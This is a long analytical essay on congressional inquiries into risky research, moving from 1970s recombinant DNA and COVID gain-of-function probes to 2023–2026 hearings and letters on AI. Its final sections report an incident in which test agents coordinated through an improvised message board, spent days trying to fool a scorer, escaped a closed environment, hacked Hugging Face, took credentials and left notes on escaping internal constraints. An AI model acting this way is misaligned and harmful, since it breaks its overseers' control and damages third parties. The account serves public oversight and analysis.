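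In the most direct test, two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the virus was far less infectious in this form than by itself. Critics had demanded such an experiment for years, but by then Congress had stopped trying to legislate.

Adlai Stevenson III, an Illinois Democrat, held three days of hearings in the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space in November 1977. The published record, *Regulation of recombinant DNA research* (1978), fills 432 pages. Berg and Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told the senators that bacteria had just produced a human brain hormone for the first time. Until then, the medical benefits of the research had been as hypothetical as its dangers.

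Stevenson also questioned William Rutter, whose department at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the guidelines. Early in 1977, researchers there used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before NIH had certified it. They destroyed the material, and NIH later approved the plasmid, so the danger was slight. But the public learned of the violation only in September, from the journal *Science*. Rutter wrote to Stevenson afterwards, complaining about how the subcommittee had treated him. The episode was the best evidence against leaving compliance to the scientists, and it happened at an institution bound by the guidelines, where NIH could at least withhold grants.

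### Why none of the bills passed

Kennedy wanted a new national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists. Rogers wanted a much simpler bill. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for Rogers's subcommittee, described it in *The Recombinant DNA Act* as a two-year interim measure that would extend the safety requirements of the NIH guidelines to all public and private research.

Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers had asked Congress for a law that spring, hoping for uniform national rules instead of different ones in each town. They turned against Kennedy's version once they saw the commission it proposed. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the bill. Others argued that nobody had found any actual hazard and that a law would create an expensive bureaucracy.

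Congress also had to decide whether a federal law should override stricter local ones such as the Cambridge ordinance. Kennedy thought towns should be free to set their own rules. Harvard lobbied hard for a strong override. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the university withdrew its support for Rogers's bill when an amendment weakened the override. Harley Staggers of West Virginia, who chaired the full commerce committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff found procedural errors in the draft, and Rogers persuaded Staggers to accept another version with the strong override restored. The committee approved it, but the House never voted on it.

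The dispute over local rules delayed the bills, and the new evidence then made them seem less urgent. The evidence probably mattered more, because Congress often settles arguments about preemption when members believe a danger is serious. The NIH guidelines also made it easier for senators to let the bills die, since most of the research took place in universities that already had to follow them.

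Congress's failure to pass the 1977 bills has looked better with time. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the kind of research they covered. NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly from 1978 as it learned more, while Congress might have been slow to amend a detailed statute. From the early 1980s, patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Most researchers were following precautions anyway, so the absence of an outbreak doesn't show that a law would have been pointless. The fear of outdated rules was also a poor reason to reject Rogers's bill, which would have expired after two years. Without it, companies followed the guidelines only if they chose to. Many did, and NIH later ran a voluntary review scheme for them, but the agency could not inspect private laboratories or punish them for accidents. This gap grew as the work moved into industry. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974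 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

Congress was right to drop Kennedy's commission once the evidence changed. It should probably have passed something like Rogers's bill, which would have required private laboratories to do only what universities already did.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

*Gain-of-function research*, as politicians use the term, changes a virus or other pathogen in ways that could make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope it will help them recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. This danger is much more direct than the one Berg had worried about, because the pathogen can already infect people or might be altered so that it can. From 2017 a federal committee reviewed some of these projects before the health department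 funded them.

NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. The institute is in the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Republicans wanted to know why the federal committee had not reviewed the research. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, under Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican, investigated from February 2023 to December 2024. It sent more than 100 letters, conducted more than 30 interviews and depositions, and reviewed over a million pages, according to its press release *FINAL REPORT*.

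The subcommittee's most valuable documents came from the private email account of David Morens, an adviser to Anthony Fauci, who then headed NIH's infectious disease institute. Morens had told colleagues to write to his personal address to keep messages out of reach of public records requests. The subcommittee first pressed NIH for records, received an incomplete set, and then subpoenaed the agency. In April 2024 it subpoenaed Morens and received 30,000 pages of emails, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Wenstrup Opens Hearing with Dr. Fauci’s Senior Advisor*. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans consider criminal charges for top Fauci aide in email scandal* reported that the emails contradicted what he had told investigators in an interview that January.

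The health department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding after the subcommittee recommended it. In August 2026 Morens pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States (Etzel, 2026, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*). The subpoena had exposed serious misconduct by a public official, but the emails did not settle where the virus came from, and hiding emails about a grant does not prove that the grant caused a pandemic.

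### The Senate's subpoenas

On 13 January 2025 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, under Rand Paul, subpoenaed 14 federal agencies, including NIH, the FBI and the CIA. Paul had sent agencies dozens of requests over four years and received refusals or heavily redacted pages. According to the committee's *Dr. Paul Issues Subpoenas to Fourteen Agencies Regarding COVID-19 Origins* (2025), he wanted to find out how the Wuhan project had escaped review and to improve oversight of such research. The Democrats did not object, so Paul could issue the subpoenas under the committee's old rules. Soon afterwards, the committee adopted a new power for him to act alone.

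Paul later put documents and interview transcripts from the investigation in an online archive, so outsiders can check at least part of the evidence. He also heard public testimony from a CIA officer, James Erdman, who accused government agencies of a cover-up.

Paul had less success with Fauci. He told Semafor (*Why Rand Paul subpoenaed Fauci*) that in June 2026 Fauci agreed to appear and then changed his mind, so Paul subpoenaed him. Days before the July hearing, Paul released more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's personal diary. At the hearing, Fauci told the senators that Paul's real aim was to put him in prison, and he refused to answer questions. Ynet's *Dr. Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Senate hearing on COVID-19 origins* reported that Gary Peters of Michigan, the ranking member, accused Paul of withholding some of the evidence from Democrats, which Paul denied.

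Paul argued that Fauci had no right to remain silent because President Joe Biden had pardoned him for his past conduct. But *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress* (Greene, 2026) reported that the pardon did not cover future lies and that Republicans had said false answers at the hearing could lead to perjury charges. Fauci therefore had reason to expect that anything he said might lead to prosecution, whether or not the Fifth Amendment protects a witness against that risk. Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026) reported that, after the committee's contempt vote, Republicans planned to send the resolution straight to the Senate's presiding officer. Three weeks later, the case had stalled because Trump administration officials doubted it, according to Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal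 flaw* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

In September the committee voted on whether to ask a court to grant immunity to another former aide to Fauci, who had also invoked the Fifth Amendment. Immunity would have obliged her to testify. Federal law requires the support of two-thirds of the committee, or 10 of its 15 members, but only the eight Republicans voted in favour, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Senate panel rejects effort to grant immunity to former Fauci aide* (2026). After years of treating the inquiry as a prosecution, Paul had no Democratic support. Even a chair who can issue subpoenas alone needs some minority votes to compel testimony from a witness who invokes the Fifth Amendment.

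### What stayed in dispute, and whether a law followed

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) found that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci has always replied that the work did not meet the regulatory definition of that term. Scientists disagree about how narrowly to define it, as Hindustan Times' *Why is Anthony Fauci testifying before Congress?* explains, so the two sides can agree on what happened in the laboratory and still accuse each other of lying. Congress could have avoided some of this dispute by writing down which experiments it was asking about.

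The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 remains unresolved. The FBI considers a laboratory leak likely, while other American intelligence agencies have favoured natural infection from an animal. The records that might settle the question are in China, where congressional subpoenas have no force.

In March 2023, soon after the House inquiry began, Congress passed a law ordering the director of national intelligence to declassify information on possible links between the Wuhan institute and the pandemic. The law, sponsored by Josh Hawley, placed no limits on research. Three months earlier, before the inquiry started, Congress had barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in certain foreign countries.

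Paul proposed the Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk biological research. The Homeland Security Committee first approved it 8 to 1 in September 2024, after Paul negotiated the text with Peters, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*. The committee approved a new version 11 to 2 in July 2025. The full Senate had not taken it up by June 2026, according to CongressDocket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025). President Trump restricted federal funding for such research by executive order in May 2025, but a later president can revoke that order.

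The bill had support from both parties on the committee despite the quarrel over Fauci. Like the 1976 NIH guidelines, it would not cover laboratories that take no federal money. But a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would require private companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

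## Congress questions AI developers, 2023 to June 2026

More than three years before Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI, members of Congress heard warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Some of the warnings came from people who were building it. The first warnings about recombinant DNA also came from researchers in the field, but Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause in the riskiest experiments and kept to it. The AI companies asked for rules while continuing to develop the technology.

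### The hearings of May and July 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law questioned Sam Altman. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, and Hawley, the ranking member, led the subcommittee together; in September 2026 they wrote to OpenAI separately. Altman testified under oath, as did Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and well-known critic of current AI.

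The senators asked many questions about elections, jobs, copyright and the mistakes Congress had made with social media. Extinction came up almost by accident. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own biggest worry. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus said he didn't believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and noted that Altman still hadn't told the senators what was. When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He neither repeated nor withdrew his earlier statement about humanity's existence.

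John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and asked each for two or three rules. Altman wanted an agency that could license the most capable models and withdraw the licence, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He told another senator that the licences were meant for future systems, and that the models then available didn't need them. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't remember large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

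Two weeks later Altman and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This made it much clearer that the concern was extinction rather than unemployment. When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction" in his opening remarks (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Hawley at that stage instead listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and said the true nightmare was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI.

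The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. He put existential risks in the most distant group and called them "at least potentially real". But he thought they were too abstract for policymakers to tackle directly, and recommended working on nearer dangers as practice.

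Amodei also stressed a nearer danger, biological attack. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI models could supply the specialised knowledge that an attacker can't find in a textbook. The models could fill in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from their progress and concluded that in two or three years there would be a substantial risk of models filling in all of them. He described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, so the public could not judge how sound his extrapolation was.

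Amodei's advice to practise on nearer risks was sensible but limited. A government that learns to test models for dangerous biological knowledge will have laboratories, staff and legal powers that it can use again. But how much biology a model knows does not show whether it will do as it is told, so the tests for loss of control have to be different. Amodei suggested that some tests measure whether a system could escape control. He also warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

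Bengio and Russell spoke about loss of control more directly. Bengio said he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. Russell said most of his work over the past decade had been on how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. He added that with large language models, nobody knew what objectives the machines had picked up in training. The table lists all six witnesses' proposals.

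| Witness | Main danger stressed | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Serious harm from much more powerful models | Licensing agency; tests for dangerous abilities; independent audits |
| Marcus | Unreliable systems, manipulation and damage to democracy | Safety review before wide release; an agency that can recall products; money for safety research |
| Montgomery | Harm from particular uses | Rules for high-risk uses; disclosure of training data; impact assessments |
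| Amodei | Biological attacks | Security for chips and models; compulsory tests before release; research on how to test |
| Bengio | Malicious use and loss of control | Licences; much more safety research; secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI |
| Russell | Loss of control | A right to know when one is talking to a machine; a ban on algorithms that decide to kill people; a kill switch; recall of systems that break the rules |

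Russell wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. No federal law required one when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three years later.

The 2023 testimony put on record what the companies' leaders said they believed and wanted. An oath does little to make a forecast more reliable, because a witness can honestly believe a wrong prediction. In 2023 Altman told Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that OpenAI would be enthusiastic about an agency to oversee its work. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, and a committee could ask him what they were and whether his view of the danger had changed as well.

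### The closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought AI was moving too fast for Congress to rely on its usual methods. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* records his view that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough. He, Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine private "insight forums" between September and December 2023.

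Hawley boycotted the first forum, which Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended, because he objected to giving the largest technology companies a private audience with senators. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the public was shut out and that senators could not question the guests aloud. Their complaint was fair, because the forums had no oath and no public transcript, so nobody could later hold a participant to an answer. One advantage of Schumer's format was that experts who disagreed could argue with each other for two hours. At the May hearing, each senator had seven minutes and often spent several of them on a speech.

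The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios". Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms", with an hour on long-term risks and an hour on solutions. He also asked the guests to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons.

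The participants were more varied than those at the July hearing. Axios (2023) listed a trade union official and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among them. PYMNTS's *Senate Grapples With AI’s Existential Threats Amid Industry’s Dueling Narratives* (2023) reported that senators would also hear from Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Russell also returned, and his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) drew partly on his sworn testimony from July.

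The organisers asked for written statements of up to five pages, and several participants published theirs. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems. Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of this. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology think tank, was also sceptical. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023) called it misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God.

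Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panel had been calmer than some of the public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In his closing remarks, he listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). One was that alignment research was key to decreasing existential risk and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. It seems unlikely that Ng and Bourgon both meant much by agreeing to that. Perhaps one of them conceded something during the two hours, but outsiders can't tell without a transcript.

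In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a "roadmap" based on the forums. It supported spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and innovation outside defence, and left most of the lawmaking to the committees. It encouraged them, for instance, to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release. Altman and Amodei had both proposed answers under oath a year earlier. Congress had not passed a law requiring such tests by June 2026.

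### Letters and former insiders, 2024

By the summer of 2024 several safety researchers had left OpenAI, and journalists had reported that the company rushed its safety tests and pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. On 22 July Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and whether it would let the government test its next major model before release. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote separately about the employment agreements.

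OpenAI replied to Schatz's group within about ten days. It stood by the promise on computing power, which it said applied to safety work across the company over several years, and said it had released most former employees from the agreements not to criticise it. It was also arranging to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model. These were fairly substantial answers to a letter the company could have ignored. But the senators had to take its word on the computing power, because they had no records of how much the safety teams had received.

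On 17 September Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four witnesses with inside experience of the industry: Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. She testified that many people at the leading companies believed they might build machines as capable as humans within 10 or 20 years, and that, at worst, the result could be human extinction.

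Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that the company had gone long periods with security weaknesses that would have let him and hundreds of other employees bypass its controls and steal its most advanced models. Toner's evidence was important because it showed that people in the industry took the risk of extinction seriously in private as well as in public. Saunders's was more useful to an investigator, because a committee with OpenAI's security records could establish whether the weaknesses had existed, how long they had lasted and which managers knew about them. It could then judge how carefully the company was guarding technology that its own leaders called dangerous.

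### The chatbot investigation of 2025

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Hawley became chair of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. His first big AI investigation concerned children. On 14 August Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with them. Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg the next day to announce an inquiry, and Senator Josh Hawley's office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025) reproduces the letter. He told Meta to preserve its records and to produce five kinds of document by 19 September:

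- every draft and final version of the rules
- a list of the products they covered, with the guides that staff used to enforce them
- safety reviews and incident reports, including anything prepared for senior managers
- public statements about children's safety, and what the company had told regulators
- records showing who decided to change the rules, when and why

Hawley's demand was well drafted because it asked for documents that already existed, including drafts and records of how decisions were made, which would have left Meta's lawyers less room to write a flattering account. House investigators had learned the most about the 737 MAX from the same kind of record.

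Zuckerberg declined to testify, and Hawley held a hearing without him on 16 September, with three parents as witnesses. Two days later, Hawley's office announced further document requests to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, with the documents due on 17 October. Hawley told the companies they could discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff if the documents contained commercial secrets. OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

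At the end of the month Hawley joined Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate's health committee, in a much weaker letter to Altman. The Senate HELP Committee (2025) asked six questions, such as whether OpenAI had procedures "to identify and track adverse events". A company can truthfully answer that question in one sentence without disclosing any events.

Hawley published his demands but apparently not the replies, so it is unclear how many documents the companies handed over. He also does not appear to have issued a subpoena, which he could not have done alone on the Judiciary Committee.

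In late October, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies check users' ages. The bill came 11 weeks after the Reuters report, following a letter, a deadline and a public hearing. The senators had little need for Meta's files to write it, because the leaked rules and the parents' testimony had already shown why it was needed. Hawley used much the same method against OpenAI in September 2026, but that inquiry concerned the risk of extinction, which had no victims' families who could testify.

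### Two bills from September 2025

Hawley also introduced two broader AI bills on consecutive days in late September 2025. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes both.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Durbin helped introduce, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue when one harmed them. A developer would be liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, which could include emotional distress. Lawsuits also produce evidence, since courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. But people could sue only after being harmed, so the bill would do more to address harm from chatbots than the risk of extinction.

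The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with Blumenthal, came much closer to what the witnesses of 2023 had asked for. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced models. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) if the energy secretary asked. Those that released a model without first complying would face a fine of $1 million a day. The department would collect data on the likelihood of accidents, including loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. It would also study whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and recommend ways to manage or prevent that, "including potential nationalization".

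Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". How fair that is depends on whether officials could reject a model or only require testing. Officials with a veto might well be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delay. Testing without a veto would be easier to defend and would still provide the evidence needed. The department would receive technical records routinely, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the Joint Committee informed, and Congress could ask officials about them without fighting a company over a subpoena.

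A fine for releasing a model might not cover the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents caused it during a test. Amodei had foreseen a similar gap in 2023, when he recommended tests at regular points during training as well as before release, so that developers could catch dangerous abilities early.

### The cybersecurity hearing of June 2026

By spring 2026, AI models could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and Congress was paying more attention to hacking. On 4 June, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on the subject. Its chair, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said the committee had already held briefings with the leading AI laboratories and opened a joint investigation into the spread of Chinese models (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

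Two days earlier, President Trump had ordered officials to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. Ogles supported the order. He worried mainly about what people might do with AI, particularly Chinese hackers attacking power grids and water systems. He also warned that models without safeguards could help someone through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. In July 2023, Amodei had expected this danger within two or three years.

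Four witnesses testified under oath. Chris Meserole directed the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers. He said the models' hacking abilities were in line with forecasts more than a year old and should not have surprised anyone. Jack Cable, who ran a software security company, said people had fixed only 6 per cent of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed after its Mythos model found them. That suggests finding flaws faster would not help defenders much until they could also fix them faster.

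Sandra Joyce, who led Google's threat intelligence group, gave evidence of actual attacks. Google had found criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, the only confirmed case it had seen. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) also described a group with suspected links to China that had used an AI agent against Asian technology companies. The agent could map a target and choose its next tool by itself, but in both cases the software was doing roughly what its users wanted.

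As a defence, Joyce recommended that companies run agents in closed-off parts of their networks, where the agents could not give themselves new permissions or contact untrusted systems. The following month, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face.

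## The Senate investigation of OpenAI, July to September 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it. The agents were supposed to work alone in closed environments. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

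According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. From 8 to 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where developers store and share code and AI models.

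Many of the agents had an exercise that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs are impossible to break into by the required route. The agents soon worked out the expected answers, but they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

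OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR. It reported that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems. The agents moved from a single server to several large groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data.

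About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had never meant to release this model. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The agents also gained access to OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, although OpenAI said their final stages of training differed.

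### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The problem began in May, during training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. An agent that couldn't reach a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. The table gives OpenAI's account of what happened next.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed an agent doing this and using the message board at around this time |
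| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal store of software | Took the store offline, then closed the gaps it had found |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resumed | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
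| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert pointed to agents inside OpenAI's systems | Began an investigation and soon stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
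| 21 July | | Announced the incident publicly |

OpenAI's decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. By then its responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board and probing the internal network. OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered, which suggests that the responders' findings were not widely shared. OpenAI reacted much more strongly on 5 July, but it restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

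OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in almost eight weeks after the first sign.

This timeline is OpenAI's own, and METR neither saw the company's report before publication nor checked it. A company determined to hide its mistakes is unlikely to have published these dates, but OpenAI could still have left others out.

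### What the outside reviewers could see

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR praised the company for being forthcoming and for supplying more data when the reviewers asked.

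OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The review excluded the events of May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report. METR said that, apart from the cuts noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the reviewers' conclusions. One of the noted cuts concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

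The transcripts were far too long for the three reviewers to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These AI readers made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the AI readers had lied. The figures for the number of agents and messages in the transcripts are probably sound, since they come mostly from searches and counts. METR's descriptions of what those agents were trying to do are less certain.

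METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that it depended on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outside reviewers. These concerns affected some drafting choices, though METR stood by its conclusions.

The reviewers also could not experiment on the research model, because OpenAI had stopped all use of it on 25 July, four days before their first visit. That was a sensible precaution, but it left outsiders unable to test whether the model would do the same thing again. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for reviewers in such cases to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, reconstruct incidents from complete records and search the training data for similar behaviour.

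OpenAI reported that it had trained the research agents during the weeks when the first message board was in use, so the model may have learned in training that such boards exist and are helpful. If it did, the July attack was partly a result of how OpenAI trains its models, and closing gaps in the test environment would not remove that cause. The training data might show whether this happened, which was the most important question the reviewers could not address.

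### The letters to OpenAI

The first formal request from Congress was bipartisan. Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, signed the letter of 31 July that asked for a briefing. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published it. Ogles had written almost six weeks before Hawley, though The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* credited Hawley with making the pressure bipartisan.

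| Sender | Date | Standing | Questions | Deadline | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez | 31 July | Chair and ranking member of a House subcommittee | Request for a briefing | None | Unclear |
| Casar and 28 other representatives | 10 August | Individual members | 23, and a request to publish the logs | 24 August | 31 August |
| Casar | 2 September | Individual member | Nine matters still open, and new questions from the August reports | 15 September | Unclear |
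| Blumenthal | 9 September | Individual senator | 7 | 24 September | Unclear |
| Hawley | 9 September, made public the next day | Chair of a Senate subcommittee | 16, and a long list of documents | 1 October | Press statement; otherwise unclear |
| Van Hollen | Reported 10 September | Individual senator | Request to give federal agencies information | Immediately | Press statement; otherwise unclear |

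Of these senders, only Ogles and Hawley were chairs who could follow up with a hearing.

Casar (2026) and his colleagues asked the most detailed questions, ranging from the timeline to what OpenAI still did not know. They asked about a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. They also asked about a model that OpenAI had released in February 2026 without some of the safeguards its own rules prescribed, even though it rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI had justified this by saying that the model could not act independently for long, and the members asked what it would do now that its models clearly could. Both questions bear on loss of control, although the letter was about a hacking incident.

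OpenAI answered a week late. It referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, METR's assessment and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of the software store. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had also handed over some of the logs. Casar (2026), who had the reply in front of him, wrote that OpenAI had failed to release them. He listed nine matters from the August letter that remained unanswered:

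- how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests
- reported cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests
- how OpenAI had rated the models under its own safety framework, when and by whom, and whether the required safeguards were in place
- how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had gone beyond its permitted limits, and how many of these cases OpenAI had disclosed
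- whether OpenAI had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency
- the instructions and scoring incentives that the models had received
- whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action, and how it knew
- what had happened to the credentials and data the models took
- whether OpenAI would guarantee that nothing similar happened again, and whether it would go on pursuing AI that improves itself before it had safeguards to ensure this

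Casar was a little unfair in places. He wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after each of the two early alerts, which is accurate for June but omits the repairs in July. He also wanted a guarantee that no company could honestly give. But OpenAI had little excuse for not supplying the counts. It could have added up its records of how often its models had broken out or, if it had no records, told Congress so, which would have been worse news.

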